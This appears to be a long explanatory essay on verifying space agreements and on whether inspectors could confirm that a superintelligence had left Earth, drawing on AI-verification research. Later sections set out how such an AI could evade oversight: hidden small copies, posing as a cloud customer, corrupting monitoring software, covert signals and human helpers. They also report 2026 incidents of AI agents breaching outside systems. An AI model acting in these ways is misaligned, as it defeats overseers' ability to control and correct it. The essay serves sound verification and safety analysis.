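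## Outer space: what the law forbids and what can be seen

The Lakota lived on the land, so they could see the miners arriving. Nobody lives in space except the crews of two space stations, so a government checking whether an agreement about space is being kept has to visit or look from a distance. The main agreement is the Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in October 1967 and now has more than 110 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

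### Stricter rules for the Moon than for orbit

Article II of the treaty, in the text published by the United Nations (2002), bars states from acquiring any part of space by claiming it, using it, occupying it or "any other means". Under Article IV, states promise not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or station them anywhere else in space. Stricter rules apply on the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes", with no military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres or weapons tests.

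A state may keep spy satellites in orbit, and even weapons other than weapons of mass destruction. A nuclear missile may also fly through space on its way to a target, because that does not place it in orbit. In the 1960s the Soviet Union tested a rocket that would send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. When the American defence secretary disclosed this in November 1967, he said it did not break the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit and the tests had probably not carried nuclear weapons.

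The drafters took the rules for celestial bodies almost directly from the Antarctic Treaty, including the exception that lets soldiers do scientific work. They could restrict territorial claims more firmly than the Antarctic Treaty, which only froze existing ones, because no state had yet claimed any part of the Moon.

The Outer Space Treaty also borrows the idea of inspection from the Antarctic Treaty, in a weaker form. Article XII opens all stations, equipment and vehicles on celestial bodies to representatives of the other parties, "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that the two sides can consult about safety and avoid disturbing the station's work. The host has no explicit veto, but it could prolong the discussion of safety. Surprise would be difficult even without the notice rule, because a spacecraft typically takes about three days to reach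 the Moon and can be tracked on the way. By comparison, American inspectors in Antarctica gave 36 hours' notice in 2020. Nobody has yet made an Article XII visit.

No state has any such right in orbit. Under Article X, governments need only consider requests to observe the flight of their space objects, and under Article XI they report on their activities only as far as they find "feasible and practicable". Coe and Vaynman's argument about what inspections reveal probably explains much of the reason for not granting this right. The most important satellites of the 1960s carried secret cameras, and an inspector close enough to rule out a bomb would also have learned a good deal about the cameras.

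### Safety zones on the Moon

In October 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a set of principles for civil work in space. More than 60 countries have now signed, though not China or Russia. The Accords are a political commitment rather than a treaty. They cover the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, as well as orbits around the Moon and Mars, but not orbits around the Earth.

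A signatory that starts work on the Moon may announce a safety zone, an area where someone else's activity could reasonably cause harmful interference. For example, a rocket landing near a station can blast it with dust. The operator should set the zone's size by accepted engineering principles, tell the other signatories and the UN secretary-general about it, and end it when the work ends. Other signatories agree to give notice and coordinate before they operate inside the zone, but they keep their right of free access to the whole Moon.

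The operator of a safety zone stays inside it and asks others to take care around it, whereas an army leaves a demilitarized zone. The operator announces where it is working and roughly what it is doing, but it may withhold commercial secrets and export-controlled technology. No outside body decides whether a zone is larger than it needs to be. An inspector might have to arrange a visit with the state being inspected, and that state could cite its safety zone as a reason to keep the inspector at a distance.

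This matters most where good sites are scarce. Near the lunar south pole, a few ridges are sunlit most of the time and lie close to dark craters that may hold ice. In August 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting head, ordered faster work on a lunar reactor, partly because the first country to build one might declare a keep-out zone. Neither the treaty nor the Accords would permit such a zone. Still, a state could occupy the best ridge and renew a "temporary" zone year after year. Signatories to the Accords also agree that extracting resources is not inherently a claim to territory, so a state could mine a crater without claiming to own it. Taking a few hundred metres of ridge this way would be a fait accompli of the kind Altman studies.

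### Cosmos 2553

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is simpler than the rules for the Moon but much harder to check. In May 2024 Mallory Stewart, an American arms-control official, spoke about an unnamed Russian satellite in a region that no other spacecraft used. Outsiders soon identified it as Cosmos 2553, according to *FAQ*, a Secure World Foundation briefing (Samson, Walton and Brett, 2025). Russia had launched the satellite in February 2022, and it orbited at an altitude of about 2,100 km.

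American officials link the satellite to a weapon that would use a nuclear explosion to disable other satellites. Russia denies developing such a weapon and says that Cosmos 2553 tests how equipment withstands radiation. Stewart replied that its orbit has more radiation than lower ones, but not enough for the accelerated testing that Russia describes. Breaking Defense's *Is Russia's Cosmos 2553 satellite a test for a future orbital nuclear* (2024) points out that no American official has claimed that a nuclear weapon is on board. The Berlin think tank SWP (2025) mentions American press reports, based on government sources, that the satellite carries a dummy warhead.

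German security sources now believe that Russia was probably testing how radiation from a nuclear explosion affects satellites, according to The Vanguard USA's *German Media* (2026). If they are right, both accounts could be partly true, because Russia would have described the experiment accurately but left out its purpose. This is another case of the dual-use problem, which watching the orbit does not solve.

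Private companies have nevertheless detected a change in the satellite's motion. When a radar beam bounces off a moving object, the beam's frequency shifts according to the object's speed towards or away from the radar. In November 2024 the pattern of shifts that LeoLabs recorded from Cosmos 2553 changed, a sign that the satellite had begun to tumble, according to Payload's *Tumbling Russian Sat Highlights Counterspace Threat*. Slingshot Aerospace's telescopes also detected the tumbling, according to The Jerusalem Post. Observers could tell how the satellite was turning at an altitude of 2,000 km, but they had no way to see inside it.

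A more serious accusation followed on 23 November 2026, when three German news organizations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). Their unnamed sources said that Russia had built the satellite several years earlier and kept it near Moscow. The German government would not confirm this. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had already reported that Russia was developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon (UA.News, 2026, *US intelligence says Russia is developing nuclear weapons satellite*).

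The Russian embassy in Berlin called the German reports "part of a propaganda campaign". President Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he had not seen them and dismissed them as "claims made by an unknown person", according to Fakti.bg's *The Kremlin Denies It* (2026). The American and German accounts support each other less than they seem to, because allied services share intelligence, and none has published the underlying evidence. Russia's denial is also weak evidence, since Russia would deny the plan whether or not it existed.

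Russia's conduct at the United Nations provides a little more evidence. In April 2024 it vetoed a Security Council resolution that restated the ban and asked states not to develop nuclear weapons for orbit. Thirteen of the 15 members voted for the resolution and China abstained. Russia argued for a ban on all weapons in space, but its own draft failed the next month by seven votes to seven. That December the General Assembly passed a resolution similar to the first by 167 votes to 4, with Russia opposed. A state with no programme to develop such weapons would have given up little by voting for the first text. But Russia has promoted the wider ban since 2008, so the veto is also consistent with bargaining for it.

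An inspector who could get close could gather more evidence. In the 1980s an American scientific satellite, Solar Max, accidentally detected gamma rays from the nuclear reactors that powered some Soviet satellites. But a stored warhead gives off far less radiation than a running reactor. In a joint experiment on the Black Sea in 1989, Soviet scientists in a helicopter detected a real warhead on a ship, but only from within tens of metres.

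Payloads would be easier to inspect before launch than in orbit. In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed an international inspectorate to examine them at launch sites, but it was never set up. Early inspection also matters because there are hardly any effective countermeasures once an armed satellite is in orbit, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Russland soll erste Atomwaffen-Stationierung im Weltall vorbereiten* (2026), and its owner could set it off at any moment. Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test in 1962, disabled at least six satellites, a large share of those then working.

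### How far radar and telescopes reach

The American military and others track more than 40,000 objects around the Earth. In low orbits they mostly use radar, which works day and night and through cloud. But the beam spreads out on the way to its target and the echo spreads out on the way back, so the signal falls with the fourth power of distance. An object in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, returns an echo about 1.7 million times weaker than the same object would at 1,000 km.

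Telescopes do better at long range because the Sun lights the object. Near the Earth, an object's brightness falls only with the square of its distance. A satellite near the Moon therefore looks a little over a hundred times fainter than it would in geostationary orbit. The volume to search is also about 760 times larger, and the Moon's glare can hide the satellite.

| Region | Distance from Earth | What observers can follow |
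|---|---|---|
| Low orbit | Up to 2,000 km | Objects about 10 cm across |
| Geostationary orbit | 36,000 km | Objects about 1 m across |
| Around the Moon | 380,000 km | No complete catalogue of artificial objects |
| Middle of the asteroid belt | About 250 million km | Dark objects about 350 m across |
| Neptune's orbit | About 4.3 billion km | Dark objects about 65 km across |

The last two rows are estimates for a single image from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a new survey telescope in Chile, if the object reflects 5% of the light that falls on it.

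Astronomers may find an object far from Earth and not know what it is. In January 2025 the office that catalogues asteroids announced a new one, then retracted the announcement within a day because the object was the car that SpaceX had launched towards Mars's orbit in 2018. In 2022 a discarded rocket stage hit the far side of the Moon. Trackers had first identified it as American and then as Chinese, but China denied that it was Chinese.

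Astronomers can tell a machine from a rock. Sunlight pushes slightly on everything it hits, and a hollow object drifts off course faster than a solid one of the same size. In 2020 astronomers took about three months to show, using this drift and the object's colour, that a supposed asteroid was a rocket stage from 1966.

### Why a machine in space gives off heat

A computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat. On Earth, air or water carries the heat away. In a vacuum the machine has to radiate it, mostly as infrared light, or it will keep getting hotter until it fails. (It could store some heat or boil off a coolant, but only for a while.) A surface of area A at temperature T radiates

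P = εσAT⁴,

where σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and ε is close to 1 for a good radiator. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), a square metre gives off about 460 watts. A machine using 1 gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need about 2.2 km² of radiating surface. At twice the temperature it would need a sixteenth of that, but it would still give off 1 gigawatt.

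To see how conspicuous this is, compare it with an asteroid, which is warm because it absorbs sunlight. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts. A dark asteroid of diameter D absorbs nearly all the light that falls on its disc and radiates it again as heat:

P ≈ 1,361 × πD²/4 watts.

This comes to about 1.07 gigawatts for an asteroid 1 km across and 21 megawatts for one 140 m across. An infrared telescope would therefore receive about as much heat from a 1-gigawatt machine as from the larger asteroid at the same distance.

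Since the 1990s, astronomers have searched systematically for near-Earth asteroids, which come within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. NASA estimates that they have found about 95% of those larger than 1 km, but slightly less than half of the roughly 25,000 larger than 140 m. On this comparison, they would probably have found a 1-gigawatt machine that had been in such an orbit for decades, but would have had a slightly less than even chance of finding a 21-megawatt one.

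The comparison overstates how easily searchers could find such a machine. It assumes that the machine radiates equally in all directions, at about the temperature of an asteroid, and follows an asteroid-like orbit. Its owner could point the radiators away from the Earth. Most surveys have also looked for reflected sunlight, and a compact machine with hot radiators and a black surface could reflect much less light than an asteroid giving off the same heat. The percentages are also the result of about 30 years of searching for objects that keep returning on predictable paths, so they do not give the chance of spotting a machine in its first year.

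An owner could hide the machine better by dividing it into smaller ones. Ten thousand machines using 100 kilowatts each would use 1 gigawatt in total, but each would give off only as much heat as a rock about 10 m across. Astronomers have found well under 1% of the near-Earth asteroids that small. An owner could also bury a nuclear-powered machine inside a large asteroid. In a dark asteroid 10 km across, 1 gigawatt would add about 1% to the heat it already gives off, and would warm it by less than 1 °C if the heat spread evenly.

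With solar power, the added heat depends on where the panels are. A free-flying machine whose panels turned 30% of sunlight into electricity would have to absorb roughly 3 gigawatts to use 1 gigawatt, and would radiate as much heat as an asteroid 1.7 km across. But panels laid over a dark asteroid would use sunlight that the rock was already absorbing, so the asteroid's total heat would barely change.

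Far from the Sun, a machine with its own power source is easier to distinguish from its surroundings. At ten times the Earth's distance, sunlight is a hundred times weaker, and an asteroid would have to be about 10 km across to radiate 1 gigawatt. A much smaller object that gave off that much heat would look very odd. However, a telescope near the Earth would have to be sensitive enough to see it and pointed in the right direction.

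### How much of the solar system has anyone searched?

Researchers who look for signs of extraterrestrial civilizations have studied a closely related problem, which is how sure anybody can be that the solar system contains no alien probes. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, considered probes between 1 and 10 m across. Let f be the fraction of a region that people have searched sharply enough to notice one, and Θ the odds, before any search, that the region is empty. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the region really is empty becomes

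Θ ÷ (Θ + 1 − f).

With even odds at the start (Θ = 1), an unsearched region has a 50% chance of being empty, and a fully searched one has a 100% chance. For the Earth, they put the fraction searched, f, between 0.7 and 1, which makes the chance at least 75%. For the Moon, they put f at 0.5 at most, which gives about 65%, and for Mars at 0.1, which gives close to 50%. For the asteroid belt and beyond, f was a thousandth or less, so people had learned almost nothing from searching.

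The even starting odds are the weakest part of this calculation. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu chose them because nobody knows the true value, and someone who put the odds against alien probes at a thousand to one would be 99.9% confident that there were none without looking. The values of f are more useful, because 1 − f is the chance that a search would miss a probe that was there. They are also rough estimates, and they exclude probes that their makers deliberately hid. Even on the Moon, a 10 m spacecraft and a 10 m boulder look alike in a photograph from orbit, so the two researchers suggest looking for unexpected heat or unusual materials.

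*A glint in the eye* (2021) finds that very few observing programmes have tested whether the solar system is free of such objects. *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) is more encouraging, noting that existing instruments can carry out much of the search and that people could send a spacecraft to examine a good candidate up close.

Newer data have improved some of these figures. NASA's lunar orbiter has photographed most of the Moon since 2011, although nobody has examined every image for machines. The sharpest camera orbiting Mars has covered only a few per cent of the planet. The Rubin Observatory found 2,104 new asteroids in about ten hours of early observations, released in June 2025, and should find millions in its ten-year survey. It also detects movement well because it photographs the same sky every few nights.

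The Rubin Observatory will miss most objects 10 m across. It could detect a dark one, fully lit, out to about 18 million km, or 47 times the distance to the Moon. A sphere of that radius takes up about one part in 15 million of the space inside Neptune's orbit. NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope due for launch in 2027, will be better suited to finding dark machines because it detects heat. NASA expects it to find two-thirds of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 m within five years, but it too will miss most of the small ones.

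### Computers in orbit

People do very little computing in space so far. In May 2025 China launched 12 satellites that process data with AI models on board, the first of a planned 2,800. That November the American company Starcloud launched a satellite of about 60 kg with one Nvidia H100, a chip common in data centres, and used it to train a small language model on Shakespeare. In January 2026 Axiom Space, another American company, put its first two data-centre nodes into orbit.

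An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts and then gives off as much heat as a sunlit rock 80 cm across. Running 30,000 of these chips would take up to 21 megawatts, while the International Space Station's solar panels could power a few hundred at most.

The plans are much larger. Google intends to launch two test satellites carrying its own AI chips by early 2027. Starcloud has sketched a 5-gigawatt station with solar and cooling panels about 4 km on a side. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Launch costs would have to fall a long way for any of this to be cheaper than building on the ground.

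Companies want these computers near the Earth because their customers are on the ground and a distant computer responds slowly. The SpaceX satellites would fly between 500 and 2,000 km up, where radar can track objects a hundredth their size. Outsiders could count the satellites, measure their heat and notice if one left its orbit, but they could not tell what the chips were computing.

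## Could humans check that a superintelligence had left Earth?

Radar and telescopes can find some of the machines in space. People would also have to search the Earth before they could believe that a superintelligence had moved there, because a program, unlike an army, can run in two places at once.

### Proposals for living apart

The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed a separation of this kind in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He expected robot companies to do nearly all useful work by about 2050, while humans lived on the taxes the companies paid. Only humans would vote, so they would write the laws and require companies to build those laws into their software. High taxes on large, dangerous facilities would push the boldest research into space. A person who wanted to become a machine without limits would have to give up the vote, the public income and the right to live on Earth. In return,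 they would get enough money to set up a home in space, where "freely compounding superintelligence" could grow for a very long time without endangering anyone on Earth.

Humans impose this rule, which restricts only where the machines live. Those who leave as individuals may do whatever they like in space. Moravec suggested that voters might let one copy of an emigrant stay, altered to prefer life on Earth.

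The physicist Max Tegmark drew the boundary on Earth instead. In one of the futures in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), superintelligences live in machine zones, humans and machines mix in other zones, and human-only zones ban any machine with human-level intelligence or above. Tegmark writes that anyone could easily tell the zones apart in satellite footage. Groups of humans created the human-only zones by forbidding the sale of property there to non-humans. They could not enforce this against a superintelligence, so the zones depend on an agreement among the superintelligences to respect everyone's property. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) sums up this future as peaceful coexistence "thanks to property rights".

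The satellite test is also limited because most minds in the same scenario are software that can move instantly between computers. A satellite would show a robot factory in a human-only zone, but not a program running in somebody's basement.

In recent posts on internet forums about AI, two contributors treat distance as a safeguard in itself and describe separation as the AI's own choice. One suggests that a superintelligence should live on a self-sustaining vessel in space, where no government could turn it into a weapon, and guide humanity without ruling it. The other would move data centres and industry off the Earth, or at least show AI systems that settling elsewhere might leave them better off than fighting humans.

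All of these schemes keep some contact with Earth. The guide in space has to talk to the people it guides, and Moravec's space laboratories send product designs to their parent companies and receive information about the market. In a 1995 magazine interview preserved in Elon University's database of predictions, the laboratories encrypt the results they radio home so that nobody else can read them.

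A promise to leave Earth contains three separate claims: no part of the AI runs on Earth, its activity in space stays within agreed regions and limits, and it does not act on Earth from a distance through messages, hired people or other AI systems.

Someone other than the superintelligence could make the first claim false. For example, a government could secretly keep a copy of the superintelligence after it left. Inspectors who found the copy could not easily tell whether the superintelligence had broken its word.

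### What inspectors could count on Earth

In 2025 and 2026, researchers worked out in some detail how governments might verify agreements on AI. They mostly considered human violators, such as a state secretly developing a forbidden model, but inspectors could use many of the same checks to look for a superintelligence that had stayed on Earth.

New chips are the easiest to count. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. If that failed, governments could stop production. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

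Those are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch could identify the buildings for only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for large facilities, so governments with intelligence services and a right of entry should do considerably better.

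Large sites are also hard to hide because they use so much power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. A 2023 estimate put the number of that size at about 500 worldwide. There are surely more now, but ten visits a week would be enough to inspect 500 sites once a year.

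Some sites might be hidden underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that satellites could probably detect the heat of a data centre on the seabed only in very shallow or calm water. Observers would be more likely to notice it during construction, which needs unusual factories and ships. The paper recommends several layers of detection because no single method is enough. Underground sites would be easier to maintain than underwater ones, and South Korea's experience with tunnels and bunkers suggests that they can be hard to rule out.

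If inspectors knew where a datacentre was, they could use its power consumption to look for signs of AI training. When thousands of chips train an AI model together, they repeat the same cycle of work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter, separate from the chips, that can detect this rhythm even when the operator claims to be running finished models and tries to disguise the training. Over a long training run, the method detected most such attempts within a day.

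*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips in a way that both the owner and the inspector could trust. The paper does not address undeclared clusters.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each could eventually provide separate evidence, but engineers have not yet built or properly tested much of the technology.

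### What could escape the count

This research covers large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of advanced chips for several months. Developing a frontier model takes that much computing, but if a superintelligence left a copy on Earth, that copy would already be developed and would only have to run.

No one knows how many chips that would take. Even if inspectors cleared 99.9% of the 20.2 million chips, the remaining 20,200 could run 20 copies that needed 1,000 chips each, or about 2,500 copies that needed eight, the number in a standard server. Baker and colleagues warn that small deployments could go unnoticed within the margins of error of power meters and similar sensors. Whistleblowers would also be less useful, because a small deployment needs few people, and a superintelligence that could look after its own machines might need none.

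Smaller sites will also become more powerful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a job that takes 100 megawatts today would take 10 megawatts in about five years, and satellites might then miss the building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. Their analysis leaves out the chips in ordinary computers and game consoles.

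A formula that Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu applied to alien probes can be used to estimate how much a search would raise the chance that Earth was clear. If that chance started at 50%, inspecting the 15% of chips in known buildings and finding nothing would raise it to 54%. Inspecting 99.9% of all chips and finding nothing would raise it to 99.9%. But this assumes that a copy is equally likely to be on any chip. An AI that knew where inspectors were going to look would put its copy somewhere else, so even a nearly complete search might hardly change the odds.

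A copy could also run in a building that inspectors visit every week. Large data centres do work for thousands of customers at once, and the superintelligence could be one of those customers under another name. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that inspectors cannot yet verify in detail what a customer's program does without seeing the customer's code or data, though encrypted computing methods are getting closer to allowing this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to screen all inputs and outputs of AI models, but users or the models themselves might disguise forbidden work as something harmless, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at this.

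Controlling copies of a superintelligence from the start would work better than searching for them later. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could encrypt a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that only chips with built-in monitoring could decrypt them. If developers did this before a superintelligence had any chance to copy itself, inspectors might be able to account for every copy. If an unmonitored copy had already got out, inspectors would still have to search for it.

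The negotiators would also have to define what counts as part of the superintelligence. An exact copy clearly does. Harder cases include a smaller model that the superintelligence trained to think as it does and a commercial model that learned from its writings. A simpler rule would ban every AI system above a certain level of ability, as Tegmark's human-only zones do. Inspectors would no longer have to decide whether a system was part of the superintelligence, but humans would give up useful systems along with dangerous ones. Many governments and companies would refuse, and small systems would still be hard to find.

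### Regions and limits in space

Checking the second claim, about what the AI does in space, depends mostly on the instruments described in the previous section, which can detect machines by their reflected light or waste heat but not what they are computing. A limit on size would be especially hard to check because the machines could grow. A country that wants a big base in Antarctica has to ship everything in, but Moravec imagined sending a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where it would use local materials to build a facility of almost any size. A record of launches from Earth would show only the colony's initial size.

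Suppose a colony starts with 1 megawatt of power and doubles it every year. At first it gives off about as much heat as a sunlit asteroid 30 m across, which astronomers would probably miss. After ten years it uses about 1 gigawatt and gives off about as much heat as a sunlit asteroid 1 km across. If the limit were, say, 10 megawatts, the colony could be using many times that by the time telescopes were likely to notice a violation.

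An empty region around the Earth would be easier to check than a ceiling on power, because any unannounced machine there would be a breach. Moravec thought the Moon might be off limits, mainly to protect how it looks. But he also told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that the region around the Earth would gradually fill with machines that were almost pure computer. Companies already plan to put many data-centre satellites there, and a superintelligence could run on one as easily as in a data centre on the ground.

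A promise by one AI would not bind the others. In the 1995 interview, Moravec considered what would happen if a company went bankrupt and left its laboratory in space with nobody in charge. He called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". An astronomer who found an unknown machine inside the empty region could not tell whether it belonged to the AI that made the promise, to a stray laboratory or to a government.

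### Fifty-eight days or eight minutes

Warning time is distance divided by speed, so it is much longer for a spacecraft than for a signal covering the same distance. The table assumes that the spacecraft flies straight at a constant 30 km/s, about the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun.

| Where the AI is | Distance from Earth | Craft at 30 km/s | Radio or laser signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geostationary orbit | 36,000 km | 20 minutes | 0.12 seconds |
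| Around the Moon | 380,000 km | 3.5 hours | 1.3 seconds |
| As far away as the Sun | 150 million km | 58 days | 8 minutes |
| Middle of the asteroid belt | 250 million km | 96 days | 14 minutes |
| Neptune's orbit | 4.3 billion km | 4.5 years | 4 hours |

A signal travels about 10,000 times faster than a craft. Moving the AI further away therefore adds months or years of warning before a craft arrives, but at most a few hours before a signal does.

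The 58 days of warning are a best case, because the warning starts when somebody sees the craft. The Rubin Observatory could spot a dark craft 10 m across only about a week before it arrived, and observers might lose several of those days waiting for the telescope to return to that part of the sky. A craft ten times as fast would cover the same distance in 17 hours.

A signal could also carry the AI itself. In December 2023 NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent data by laser at 267 megabits a second from 31 million km away. At that rate, a trillion-byte file, about the size of some large AI models today, would arrive in a little over eight hours. The AI would need a receiver and enough chips already on Earth, but it could return before anyone saw anything move.

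Distance makes secret messages harder to receive, because a signal spreads out as it travels. A signal sent from as far away as the Sun would be 17 million times weaker on Earth than one sent by the same transmitter from geostationary orbit. Receiving data at the same speed would take a dish 2.5 km wide instead of a 60 cm household dish. Large receivers are easy to find, and governments could license and inspect them. But the AI could build a much bigger transmitter or aim a narrower beam, and a short message doesn't need a fast connection, since a thousand letters would take eight seconds at a thousand bits per second.

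The delay also rules out ordinary conversation, since an AI as far away as the Sun would wait more than 16 minutes for a reply. Tegmark points out that managing a mind spread over large distances from one place would be inefficient, because its fast local parts would spend most of their time waiting. The obvious remedy for an AI in deep space is to leave an agent on Earth with authority to act alone. Such an agent becomes more useful as the AI moves further away, so distance may make the first claim harder to keep.

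### Acting on Earth without being there

Moravec and Tegmark both expected influence to be a problem even if the machines obeyed the law. Moravec's robot companies study their human customers so closely that they can steer them with small cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". In Tegmark's scenario, the machines respect the human-only zones but could persuade the inhabitants to campaign to change the rule on land sales. Some people might sell to save a sick child, and the machines would then gain the land without anyone breaking an agreement.

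An agreement could ban all contact, so that any message between Earth and the AI would clearly be a breach. But humans would lose the medicines and designs that make the arrangement attractive, and governments would have to stop their own citizens from listening. India has trouble keeping visitors away from one small island, and far more people would probably want to hear from a superintelligence, which they could do without travelling.

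It might be more realistic to let the AI send whatever it liked through a single official set of receivers, whose operators would publish everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a recording device for computer clusters that could serve as a model, but both systems would miss any links that people didn't know about. Readers would also have to understand the messages. Engineers might check that a design for a power station worked and still overlook a feature that mattered only when a thousand stations had it.

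Hired people are easier to trace than ideas because somebody has to pay them. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how to use publicly available evidence to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They recommend watching for odd bills and unusual purchases of computing, and suggest that budgets and procurement records could show an institution gradually drifting towards an AI's aims. Such records would be less useful where people helped without being paid, or did not know whom they were working for.

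The superintelligence could also send instructions to other AI systems on Earth. Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to a few large cloud companies the most reliable thing to monitor at present, because most advanced AI reasoning runs on those companies' computers. A superintelligence with its own chips in space would not need the companies for its own thinking, but the systems it instructs on Earth might. Those systems would leave fewer traces if they ran on private machines. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public evidence alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

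The AI might still influence Earth without sending any signal. Before it left, it could have written software that banks and power companies still used, trained other models, or won over people who went on pursuing its aims. An inspector who recorded every message after the departure would not detect this influence.

### How late people found out in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents accessed external systems that their owners had not meant them to touch. None of these agents was a superintelligence, but the dates of the incidents show how long people took to discover them.

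From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The public waited longer in other cases. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In late September the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer, although the agencies may have known earlier. OpenAI was faster after an agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, and had published a report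 by the 25th, according to the Press Trust of India.

Nine days is long enough for about 780 messages and replies between Earth and an AI as far away as the Sun. The delays might also be longer with a superintelligence in space, because nobody on Earth would have records from its machines, whereas the companies owned the computers their agents ran on and could examine the records afterwards. We also know only about the incidents that somebody discovered. But the July attack came during a test, when few people were expecting one, and the quicker report in September suggests that owners can improve once they know what to look for.

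### Who would do the looking

The Rubin Observatory's system is designed to issue millions of alerts a night, far too many for people to examine. Software has to select the ones worth examining, and by the time anyone was checking on a superintelligence, AI would probably have written much of that software. If the superintelligence had influenced it, finding nothing would be only weak evidence that nothing was there. Adding telescopes that used the same software would not help, because they would miss the same things.

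Simpler instruments would be easier to trust, as the ground sensors in Sinai were. People could keep some telescopes off all networks, running software from before the superintelligence existed, and compare their results with those of newer telescopes. The isolated telescopes would detect less, but they could show whether the newer ones were leaving out bright objects.

Observers could also test the instruments in secret. In 2010 physicists looking for gravitational waves let a small group add a false signal to the data, and the rest learned it was false only after analysing it and drafting a paper. Astronomers could add false moving objects to telescope images, or launch a small dark spacecraft without telling those who search for such objects. Such a test works only if the software cannot distinguish it from a real observation. Baker and colleagues raise this problem for checks on commercial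 AI products, since a dishonest company might recognize the inspectors' questions and answer them differently.

On Earth, humans could do more of the checking themselves. They can walk through a building, count the chips and read an electricity meter that they made and sealed. The more powerful methods, such as security features inside chips, depend on designs and factories that few people fully understand and that AI may increasingly help to run. Baker and colleagues recommend open designs that many experts have examined, which would help as long as the experts did not all rely on the same AI.

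Bollinger and colleagues want monitors who are independent of the companies that develop AI, and they warn that people check an AI's work less carefully once it has proved useful. AI help has become ordinary in research. Their own study, for example, used AI tools to transcribe interviews and help find themes, though human researchers conducted the interviews and reviewed the results. Monitors of a superintelligence would have to do without some of this help, or get it from older, weaker systems that the superintelligence had never been able to alter.

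### What inspectors could honestly announce

Baker and colleagues observe that a violator who wants to avoid detection will pick the route least likely to be noticed. The whole system is then about as strong as its weakest check. As an invented example, inspectors might have a 95% chance of finding a large data centre on Earth, an 80% chance of seeing a big spacecraft approach, a 10% chance of finding a small copy and a 5% chance of recognizing a harmful message. With numbers like these, an AI that sent a harmful message would have about a 95% chance of going undetected, however good the telescopes were.

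The better checks would still limit what the AI could do. If inspectors tracked new chips and visited every large site, a superintelligence that remained on Earth would have to stay small and probably work more slowly than it could in space. If telescopes covered the space around Earth, it could not easily bring in much machinery without giving days or weeks of warning. It would have to work through small copies of itself and human helpers, and each one it added would increase the chance that somebody noticed.

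Inspectors looking for a superintelligence should word their findings more carefully than South Korea's government did in 2018, when it vouched for underground rooms that nobody had properly examined. After a successful search, the inspectors could say that they had found no sign of it at any known large data centre, that they had accounted for the chips made since a certain date, and that no large unknown machine had come within a stated distance of the Earth. They could not say that it had left, or that it was not influencing anyone. How reassuring this would be depends on what a superintelligence could do with a small number of chips, and Baker and colleagues caution that advanced AI may be dangerous even without running at a large scale.

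## Would a superintelligence stay in its domain?

Even if inspectors somehow established that a superintelligence had left the Earth and was not influencing anyone there, people would still have to ask whether it would come back. When it left, it might sincerely intend to stay away and be too weak to return by force. But people could infer little from this about its intentions or strength fifty years later, when it could be a thousand times larger.

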